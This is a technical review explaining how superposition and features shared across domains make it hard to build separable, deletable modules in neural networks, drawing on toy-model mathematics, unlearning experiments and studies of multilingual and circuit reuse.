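# Superposition and Shared Features as Obstacles to Separable Modules in Neural Networks

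## What are superposition, shared features and separable modules?

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and passes the result to the next. Gradient descent adjusts the weights over many examples, in whatever direction lowers the network's error. This procedure doesn't reward storing different kinds of knowledge separately. Knowledge of biology and knowledge of history end up in the same matrices, and nobody can simply identify and delete the weights that hold one of them.

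Some researchers want to build networks from separable modules, which would make that possible. Two properties of trained networks make such modules hard to obtain. Superposition means that a layer represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap. Shared features are properties that several domains use, such as English grammar in both biology and history texts. Both problems are often called "entanglement", but they have different remedies. A third condition looks like superposition but is easy to fix.

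### Activations, features and neurons

When an input passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A layer with 512 activations gives every input a position in a 512-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", usually as a direction in that space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation vector extends in its direction. With several features present, the vector is a sum:

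$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. Researchers disagree about what else should count as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which gave the field most of its vocabulary, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property a person can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. They choose the last and admit that it is slightly circular.

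A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation vector in a layer where the coordinates are special, usually because an activation function acts on each one separately, as ReLU does when it replaces negative numbers with zero. This somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons. The residual stream of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. By contrast, no such function acts on its coordinates, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything.

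Even where neurons are special, many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's behaviour.

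### What a separable module must do

A module is a named group of neurons or weights meant to do one job. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) start by dividing a layer into blocks of adjacent neurons, and they point out that this determines where the modules are but doesn't give any of them a role. A network can have clear internal boundaries and still spread each job across all of its blocks. For the same reason, *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity, where connections are denser within groups than between them, from functional modularity.

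Ablation tests a module's role by setting the module to zero and measuring what the network loses. The test uses forget data, which exercise the capability that should disappear, and retain data, which exercise everything that should stay. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on children's stories. Their forget set was every story containing a word such as "forest", "tree" or "woodland", which came to 20% of the data, and their retain set was all the other stories.

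Their stated goal also serves as a definition of separable. After the deletion, the network must do badly on forget data but still do well on retain data, where any loss is collateral damage. The capability must also not return after a little retraining, which they checked by retraining on 64 forget stories.

The retraining condition is there because a network can stop showing a capability without having lost it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained a tiny network to stop reporting one feature, then restored one number, that output's bias, to its old value. Detection of the feature rose from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

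The practical reason for wanting separable modules is to remove hazardous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons. Developers can try to filter it out of the training data, but sufficiently accurate labels are expensive. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the harmful documents at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Using it means discarding over 8% of the training data. If the knowledge sat in a known part of the network, developers could train on everything and delete that part afterwards.

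The other reason is understanding, since a part that works alone can be studied alone. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, expect interpretability to become much easier if a network decomposes into smaller modules, and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) expresses the same hope about splitting networks into meaningful clusters.

### Rotated features

Two neurons whose activations can be negative can represent a biology feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a history feature with the direction (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Deleting the first neuron damages the two features equally and leaves them pointing in opposite directions.

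But the directions are at right angles, so rotating the picture by 45° gives each feature its own axis. Deleting the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead of a neuron removes biology completely and leaves history unchanged. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this picture in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to argue that a definition of superposition has to refer to feature directions, because neuron responses depend on the choice of coordinates and the angles between features do not.

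Neurons can respond to several variables for reasons other than superposition. The LessWrong essay gives multiplication as an example. A layer of ReLU neurons can compute $xy$ by approximating $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtracting the second from the first. The individual neurons respond to both $x$ and $y$, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked directly for this harmless kind of apparent entanglement in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They used a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, which requires that ablating one part harms task A but spares task B, and that ablating another part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and picked two, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger.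 In networks with the tanh activation function, ablating whole neurons scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation, ablating directions found by a rotation scored 0.37, and ablating directions found by a more general linear map scored 0.47.

So a layer full of polysemantic neurons can still be at least partly modular. However, the two tasks share no computation, which makes them a favourable case for finding modules. Saha and colleagues report a similar split between syntax and meaning in pretrained language models, but the method they describe checks which sentences are close together in each subspace, which is weaker evidence than an ablation.

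### Features in superposition

Now put three features into the same two neurons: biology at (1, 0), history at (−0.5, 0.87) and music at (−0.5, −0.87). The directions are 120° apart, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues saw emerge in small trained networks. Reading the strength of one feature means taking the dot product of the activation vector with its direction, and the result has two parts:

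$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The sum on the right is interference, the error that other features cause in the reading because their directions overlap. Here each overlap is −0.5. A text about history alone gives biology a reading of −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the error does no harm. Interference becomes harmful when features occur together. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as for an input with no active features.

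Deleting one feature from this arrangement also disrupts the other two. Removing biology's direction means setting the first neuron to zero, which leaves history at (0, 0.87) and music at (0, −0.87), pointing in opposite directions. Before the deletion, a text on the history of music gave a reading of 0.5 for both features. Afterwards they cancel, and both readings are zero. No other linear edit avoids the problem, because biology's direction is exactly minus the sum of the other two, so any linear map that leaves history and music unchanged also leaves biology unchanged.

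Rotation doesn't help either, because it leaves the angles between features unchanged. Shi and colleagues show that for $d$ features of unit length in $m$ dimensions, with $d$ greater than $m$, the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct features is at least $d(d-m)/m$. For three features in two dimensions, the sum is at least 1.5, and the 120° arrangement reaches this minimum. With a third neuron, each feature could have its own axis and the overlap could fall to zero.

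More width therefore makes a clean layout possible but does not guarantee one. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random initialisation, regularisation and noise put several features on one neuron early in training. Further training then reinforced this accidental overlap, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Whether large language models use superposition is still an open question. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes it as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and methods that search for interpretable directions find such directions even where there is no superposition.

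### Features that two domains share

In the last picture, the first neuron responds to English grammar and the second to protein names. Each neuron has one meaning, and the two directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Biology texts use both neurons and history texts use only the first, so deleting everything biology texts use would also remove the grammar that history texts use.

In this example, the solution is to delete only the protein neuron, since it is harmless for the network to keep its grammar. Separation is harder when the common feature is a large part of the dangerous capability. Cloud and colleagues observe that biological knowledge includes much of what a person would need to build a biological weapon, and concede that removing one capability may *necessarily* harm another that depends on the same knowledge. Extra neurons do not change this, because the network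 would have to learn the common feature twice, once for each domain, and ordinary training does not reward this duplication.

Researchers can easily measure superposition and shared features together without noticing. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) counts two people or places as superposed when their internal representations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer, and warns that an update aimed at one will also shift the other. But the representations of two senators might align because the network has squeezed unrelated features together (superposition) or because both contain the feature "senator" (a shared feature). The warning holds in either case, but only the alignment caused by superposition would go away in a wider network.

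### The argument against separable modules

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. A capability depends on features. Deleting a module removes the capability for good only if the module contains the features that the capability depends on.
2. A network represents far more features than its layers have dimensions. Features from unrelated domains therefore overlap, and no choice of coordinates gives each domain a space of its own.
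3. Domains also have features in common, and a wider network would still have only one copy of each.
4. So a module large enough to remove the capability also contains things the retain data depend on, and deleting it causes collateral damage. A module small enough to avoid the damage leaves so much behind that brief retraining restores the capability.
5. Training could forbid the overlap and the sharing, but only by paying for extra width and duplicate features. At a fixed size the price is a worse network, and a penalty that targets only the visible connections between modules will push the overlap somewhere the penalty does not reach.

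Superposition supports step 2, that unrelated domains overlap, and shared features support step 3. Either would be enough to cause the collateral damage in step 4, but they have different requirements for separation in step 5. With superposition, separation depends on how much width someone is willing to add to the network. A shared feature has to be copied or left in place, in which case whatever part of the capability it carries also remains.

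Some direct evidence already supports step 4. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares six language models that differ in how much biology is mixed with everything else. It reports roughly four times less collateral damage in the least mixed model under two of three removal methods.

The "therefore" in step 2 is the weakest part of the argument, because a layer can have superposition and still have separable modules. Suppose a layer has four neurons and six features, three from biology and three from history. The biology features could point 120° apart in the plane of the first two neurons, and the history features could do the same in the plane of the other two. The layer is in superposition because it has more features than dimensions, but deleting its first two neurons removes all the biology features and leaves the history features unchanged.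 Superposition rules out separable modules only if training lets features from different domains overlap.

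## Why does training pack features of unrelated domains together?

Whether a trained layer keeps biology and history in separate groups of neurons depends on which features overlap. Interference does most of its harm when two features are active on the same input, so overlap is least harmful between features that are rarely active together, such as one for cell membranes and one for medieval kings.

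*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a neuron that Olah and colleagues described in 2017, which responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. The explanation for such odd pairings came in 2022, from a network small enough to work through by hand.

### A network that compresses and restores its input

Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their toy model themselves, so they always knew what the network had to represent. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore the original:

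$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$ in the hidden space. The network uses the same matrix to write features in and read them out, so features with overlapping directions interfere. The network also adds a constant bias to each output before the ReLU, and $b$ is the list of these biases.

Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

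$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Importance stands in for how much a feature would help a real network. For example, a floppy-ear detector helps a lot in a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, while some other detector might hardly help.

Without the ReLU, the network never packs. Its loss then behaves roughly like this:

$$\sum_i I_i (1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

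The left sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, and the right sum grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, adding an extra feature never reduces the left sum by more than its overlap increases the right sum, so the network keeps the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

The ReLU changes the sum on the right. For an input with one active feature at strength 1, the loss becomes:

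$$\sum_i I_i \bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

The ReLU turns negative readings into zero, so a negative overlap between two features adds no error. A negative bias can cancel the effect of a small positive overlap, but it also shrinks the readings of features that are present.

Inputs with several active features still produce interference. But an input pattern with $k$ active features has probability $(1-S)^k S^{n-k}$, so when features are rare, nearly all the loss comes from inputs with one active feature or none. Overlap adds almost no error on those inputs.

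Elhage and colleagues observed this in a network with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

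The changes from one layout to the next are abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and a single hidden dimension, varying the importance of one feature and the sparsity of both, with ten networks at each setting. The feature whose importance they varied was either missing, had the dimension to itself, or shared it with the other feature in an antipodal pair, and the borders between these three outcomes were sharp. They confirmed the border mathematically by showing that the loss curves of two layouts cross, so the best layout jumps from one to the other. Something similar happened when they made one feature of the pentagon rarer. The other four moved towards it, and when it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the rare feature vanished.

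### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The sum runs over all features, including feature $i$, so it is roughly the number of features that share that direction. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$. Each feature in an antipodal pair has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. Three features in a plane at 120° to one another each have $D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$.

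In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the $D_i$ values clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (twisted cubes). When the packing was efficient, the $D_i$ added up to about the number of hidden dimensions. For example, the three features at 120° use $3 \times 2/3 = 2$ dimensions. Shi and colleagues explain that this total can never exceed the width of the layer.

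Training therefore has to divide a limited width among features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which calls this width capacity, describes a trade-off in which each feature's share depends on how much it reduces the loss. Many features get a whole dimension or none. Shi and colleagues add that features share dimensions in that paper's model only if their values are more heavy-tailed than a bell curve, which is typical of features that are usually zero and occasionally large. Building separate modules fixes each domain's share of the width in advance, even if a different split would give a lower loss.

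### Two features in one dimension

The case of two features and one hidden number shows what the network gains by packing. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability $p$. An active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average of its square is 1/3.

The network could keep one feature and drop the other, with $W = [1, 0]$. It then reconstructs the kept feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the dropped one, which gives an average loss of $p/3$. Using the bias to output the dropped feature's average value, $p/2$, on every input lowers the loss slightly, to $p/3 - p^2/4$.

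Or it could store both in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$. The hidden number is $x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If the features are active together at 0.9 and 0.4, the hidden number is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are off by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two such random values has an average square of 1/6, and the error occurs twice, so the whole cost is

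$$\frac{P(\text{both active})}{3}$$

If $p = 0.1$ and the features are independent, both are active on 1% of inputs. The opposite layout then has a loss of 0.0033, while dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.031, about nine times as much. If the two features never appear together, the opposite layout represents both in one dimension with no loss.

The features don't have to be very rare for packing them together to be better than dropping one. With independent features, $p^2/3$ stays below $p/3 - p^2/4$ until $p$ reaches 4/7, so dropping one is better only if each feature is present on more than half of all inputs.

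A different layout works better for features that usually appear together. The network can represent both in the same direction, with $W = [0.71, 0.71]$, and estimate each as half their sum. The loss is then $p/3 - P(\text{both active})/4$. At $p = 0.1$, the three layouts compare as follows.

| Layout | Never together | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one, drop the other | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
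| Opposite directions | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.033 |
| Same direction | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.0083 |

The opposite layout is better than the shared one as long as fewer than four in seven of the inputs that contain one feature also contain the other. Two features from unrelated domains will nearly always occur together less often than that, though two words of a fixed phrase may well occur together more often.

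The opposite layout depends heavily on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues analyze this layout for features that are either on or off, and find that the best linear readout of the hidden number recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe (a linear predictor fitted to the activations) can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network itself recovers almost perfectly.

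### Which features end up sharing

In larger toy networks, the pairs, triangles and pentagons of features often sit in blocks at right angles to one another. These blocks would be ideal modules if each held the features of one domain, but training favours filling each block with features from different domains, because they are active together less often.

Suppose half of all texts are about biology and half are about history. Each domain has two features, and each feature is active in 20% of its own domain's texts and in none of the other's. The layer has two neurons.

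- In a modular layout, the two biology features take opposite directions on one neuron and the two history features do the same on the other. Both biology features are active in 2% of all texts, and so are both history features. The total cost is $2 \times 0.02/3 \approx 0.013$.
- In a mixed layout, each neuron holds one biology feature and one history feature. These never meet, and the cost is zero.

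Deleting a neuron removes one whole domain from the modular layout, but half of each domain from the mixed layout. Gradient descent minimises the loss, and nothing in the loss favours the modular layout. Only extra width would make the two layouts equally good, because with four neurons every feature can have its own.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on nearly this problem. They gave a two-dimensional network two pairs of features, and the features in each pair were always active together. The network placed the two features of each pair at right angles, so each pair spanned the whole layer and overlapped with the other pair. The same happened with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call the result a "local orthogonal basis", because each set shows hardly any superposition when viewed alone. They consider this good for interpretability, since a researcher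 who studies one kind of input could treat its features as if they didn't overlap. It is bad for modules, however, because each set's ten nearly perpendicular directions span all ten dimensions, so no part of the layer belongs to just one set.

In networks trained on pairs of features that were never active together, the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. With three pairs of co-occurring features in a plane, there was too little room for perpendicular directions, and the two features in each pair ended up side by side.

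Larger sets follow the same pattern. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) used two sets of 100 features each. Each input activated two features from only one of the sets, at random strengths. The effective weight from one feature to another, which in this model is the overlap of their directions, varied more between sets than within them. Some weights between sets were very large and negative, which indicates opposite directions. The strongest overlaps were therefore between features from different sets, which were never active together. Olah et al. ask readers to place low confidence in this informal note, and the result comes from an appendix, but it agrees with the arithmetic.

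Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 small autoencoders and followed two features, A and B. When both were present in an input, a gate removed one of them with a set probability. They called a run antipodal if the cosine between the two features' directions was below −0.9, where −1 means exactly opposite. The number of antipodal runs rose with the gate's probability, from 13 of 240 with the gate off to 61, 76 and 89 at 25%, 50% and 75%, and 116 with the gate always on.

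The low starting figure is unsurprising, because without the gate B is one of many equally good partners for A. The rise is harder to explain, because the gate also makes each feature slightly rarer, and rarer features pack more easily anyway. When the gate is fully active, features present on half of all inputs drop to 37.5%. Samanta and colleagues therefore don't present the sweep as a clean test of co-occurrence. But the largest single jump came at the 25% setting, which lowers the frequency of even the most common features only from 50% to about 47%, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain it. Training also doesn't always find the optimal layout. With the gate always on, just over half the runs ended in some other arrangement.

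A bound by Garg and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, suggests how much width separate modules would need. It applies to layers from which one linear map can read any combination of up to $k$ active features out of $d$. The required width grows at most like $k^2 \log d$, so the bound rises much faster with the number of features active at once than with the total number of features.

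Suppose a network covers 100 domains with 10,000 features each, and every input uses only one domain. A single shared space must hold a million features, which takes width proportional to $k^2 \log 1{,}000{,}000$. A hundred separate modules each need width proportional to $k^2 \log 10{,}000$, or about 67 times as much in total. The formula ignores constant factors and assumes well-chosen layouts, which trained networks may not reach, so 67 is only an illustration. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because a shared space can reuse all its dimensions for whichever domain is active, while a biology module goes unused when the text is about history.

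### When interference helps

The evidence so far comes from artificial features in tidy sets. Real features co-occur in looser patterns. For example, "December" appears often with "January", sometimes with "football" and rarely with "enzyme". In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on the statistics of real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding stop words such as "the". Each input recorded which of those words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs.

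They found that interference can help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages, so if their directions partly align, "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas" on inputs where "Christmas" is usually present. The network relies almost entirely on this effect to reconstruct "Beatles". It barely reconstructs the word when no other word is in the input, but in real passages it explains more than half of the variance of "Beatles", because the band members' surnames and other related words push the reading up. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contain "Beatles". When such words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading.

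A narrow layer and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, both strengthen this effect. With 200 hidden dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but weight decay brought them back. Prieto and colleagues explain why. If each of $d$ features keeps a direction of length 1, the squared lengths add up to $d$. If the network stores only the $m$ main patterns of co-occurrence, they add up to $m$. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the first sum is 50 times the second, so weight decay favors storing only the main patterns.

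In another experiment, they trained networks on twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the features formed a ring with neighbours side by side. With six to ten, they formed antipodal pairs, and with twelve, each had its own axis. The one-dimension table also suggests that when features often appear together and dimensions are very scarce, sharing a direction gives a lower loss than pointing in opposite directions.

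If related features share directions, a domain takes up fewer dimensions than it has features, and someone who found those dimensions could delete much of the domain at once. That is the most encouraging result so far for separable modules. But removing a single feature would be harder, because deleting the direction of "Beatles" would leave all the words the network infers it from.

But clusters can still overlap. The network has to fit them all into the same 200 dimensions, and a compact cluster isn't necessarily at right angles to its neighbours. Prieto and colleagues display the clusters with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and tries to keep neighbours close. The map doesn't preserve angles, so it can't show whether the clusters overlap, and the experiments didn't measure how much deleting one cluster damages the others.

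Clustering also doesn't fully explain how networks represent real words. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear map could recover the strength of 522 words, the most frequent ones, mostly through helpful overlap. Recovering another 4,073 words required a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which filters out interference. A narrow specialist domain contains mostly infrequent words, so its features would more often rely on filtering, which works best when the overlapping features rarely occur together. Prieto and colleagues can't yet fully explain when one mechanism dominates the other, and their network, an autoencoder for word lists, is much simpler than a language model.

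### Overlap by accident

A shortage of neurons is only one cause of overlap, since Lecomte and colleagues found that features can also overlap by accident in networks with neurons to spare. They also proved that random starting weights make a constant fraction of features collide, and *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that this holds even when neurons outnumber features.

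If each of $n$ features were assigned to one of $n$ neurons at random, about 63% of them would share a neuron with at least one other feature. With ten times as many neurons as features, nearly 10% still would. These chance collisions don't depend on subject matter, so in a network that covers ten domains of equal size, about nine out of ten of the features that share a neuron with a given feature would come from a different domain.

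Accidental overlap also mixes features that a modular design needs to keep apart, but it has a different cause from the packing in the toy model and should be easier to remove. When neurons are plentiful, a layout with one neuron per feature reconstructs the input just as well, so a better starting point or a small penalty could in principle separate the features without making the network worse. Separating two features in a network with too few neurons means giving one of them up.

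Either of the two causes can produce a polysemantic neuron, so Shi and colleagues call a layer superposed in the full sense only if it has more recoverable features than dimensions.

### How much superposition language models have

That evidence is hard to get for a language model, because researchers don't know its list of features in advance. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, avoided this problem by treating every token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature. A language model has more than fifty thousand tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions. Its last matrix turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. Each row of this matrix corresponds to one token and serves as that token's direction.

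Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. A model without superposition would have long rows for its most frequent tokens, at right angles to one another, and its other rows would be close to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude from the lengths and overlaps of the actual rows that these models are in strong superposition, meaning that they represent all the tokens with rows that overlap. The average squared overlap between two rows shrank roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, which corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.016 at a width of 4,096.

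That is tiny next to the −1 of an antipodal pair. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a token can overlap very slightly with tens of thousands of others instead of having one opposite partner. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, and Liu and colleagues didn't sort the overlaps by subject, so the measurement shows that the tokens crowd a small space but not whether unrelated tokens overlap more than related ones.

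Liu and colleagues' other evidence comes from how the loss changes with a model's width, $m$. In a version of the toy model with strong superposition, the loss was proportional to $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies. With weak superposition, the rate at which it fell depended on those frequencies. For the real models, they fitted the loss as the sum of a term that falls as a power of the width and a term that doesn't depend on width. The exponent was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, compared with the toy model's prediction of 1. For Chinchilla, a family of language models from DeepMind, they inferred an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$ from published results. Shi and colleagues accept that the fits support a connection between superposition and the performance of larger models, but consider the mechanism still unproven. The toy model leaves out the transformer layers, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge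 must add a loss of their own.

If they are right, superposition is a large part of why wider models perform better, which gives designers a reason to want more of it. In their toy model, networks with stronger superposition reached a lower loss at the same width. They suggest encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones, and they interpret some recent architectures that train faster as already doing this. Building separable modules would go against that advice.

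The amount of superposition probably also varies with depth. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers represented many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to single high-level features. If those high-level features include ones that mark a subject area, the middle layers would be a better place to look for modules than the early ones.

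Counts of polysemantic neurons in language models also have a flaw. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier work on these neurons had not checked whether the inputs that seem to activate a neuron for several concepts simply share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both finance and rivers looks as if it mixes two unrelated features, but it may represent only the word itself.

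## What happens when two domains need the same feature?

If a neuron represents only the word "bank", a wider layer wouldn't split it in two, because texts about finance and texts about rivers need the same feature. A designer who wants one module per domain therefore has to decide where the shared features go, however large the network is.

### Why training keeps one copy

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, calculated how much a second copy of a feature adds to the weight decay penalty in a network with one hidden layer that learns two tasks at once. The penalty here is the sum of all the squared weights. They argue that gradient descent from small starting weights behaves in roughly the same way even without an explicit penalty.

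Suppose one hidden neuron detects a feature $s$. Its input weights have length $a$, and its output weights $b_A$ and $b_B$ carry the signal to tasks A and B. Task A then uses the feature with strength $m_A = a\,b_A$, and task B with strength $m_B = a\,b_B$. The penalty on the neuron is $a^2 + b_A^2 + b_B^2$. With the two strengths fixed, the best choice of $a$ brings it down to

$$2\sqrt{m_A^2 + m_B^2}$$

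Two separate neurons, one for each task, have a total penalty of $2m_A + 2m_B$, which is always more than the penalty for one shared neuron. If both tasks use the feature with strength 1, the penalty is 2.83 for the shared neuron and 4 for the two copies. Sharing saves proportionally more when one task needs the feature only a little. With $m_A = 1$ and $m_B = 0.1$, adding task B to the existing neuron raises the penalty by about 0.01, while giving it a private copy raises the penalty by 0.2, twenty times as much. Neither penalty depends on the number of neurons in the layer, so the advantage of a single copy doesn't shrink as the network grows.

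This is a preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well, so a strong enough incentive to keep copies could override it. But sharing also helps a network learn. Lippl and Lindsey trained networks on 1,024 examples of one task and varied the number of examples of a second. When the two tasks relied on the same features, networks trained on both generalised better on the second task than networks trained on it alone. A module that has to learn its own copy of $s$ from only its domain's texts loses this benefit, which matters most for a small specialist domain.

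*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) attributes sharing between languages to limited capacity, and cites Dufter and Schütze's observation that having too many parameters may hinder multilingual performance. If limited capacity causes sharing, a very wide network might share less than a narrow one. The formula above predicts otherwise, but it describes a much simpler network and assumes that training reaches the optimal solution.

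### How much networks reuse

Cloud and colleagues found reuse in a network trained on handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder on only the digits 5 to 9, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the frozen encoder's output. The average error per pixel was 0.08 both for 5 to 9 and for 0 to 4, which were not in the encoder's training data. Presumably the encoder had learned strokes and curves that every digit contains. Penalising the size of the encoding made the encoder more specialised. This raised the error on the unseen digits to 0.27, but it also raised the error on the training digits from 0.08 to 0.11. Cloud and colleagues call a separation between digits "unnatural" for this kind of task.

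Languages are a larger test, because a model could in principle learn French and Chinese as separate domains. Riemenschneider and Frank followed three multilingual models through training. Early on, in the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model, a simple classifier could identify the input language from any layer. By step 400,000 its accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dropped in the middle layers, recovering only near the output. They then scored every neuron on how well it detected each of 200 concepts, such as "house" or "earthquake", in each language. Over training, the neurons that detected a concept in one language increasingly detected it in the others, so training seems to have merged what began as something like separate copies. When they used Spanish text to find a concept's neurons and then forced those neurons on, the model wrote coherent English about that concept.

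Larger models appear to share more features. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and later features put the answer in the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports a similar trend across several model families, where the proportion of shared neurons rose with multilingual ability. Larger and newer models also see more data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of width. Still, if models shared features mainly because they lacked width, we would expect larger models to share less.

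*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the mixture of languages in training and found shared representations even in models without a dominant language. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified only 540 language-specific features among about two million candidates. The remaining candidates are not necessarily shared by all languages, since many may be rare or meaningless. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, while language-specific features were mostly in the middle and late layers.

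Translations carry the same content, so languages are a favourable case for reuse. Biology and history share less, and the closest evidence on such pairs comes from studies of circuits, the sets of components that account for one behaviour. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for two tasks, completing a sentence with the right person's name and giving the colour of an object from a list. Attention heads move information between words in a transformer, and the two circuits shared 25 of 32 of them (78%). Both tasks involve picking one candidate from the preceding text, which probably explains the overlap. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for judging whether one number is greater than another has almost nothing in common with the circuit for the name task.

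Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether such overlap reflects a shared method. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, ablated each circuit, and compared the damage to its own task with the damage to the other tasks. When circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between the attention layers), ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, and circuits for different tasks barely overlapped unless the tasks were near-duplicates.

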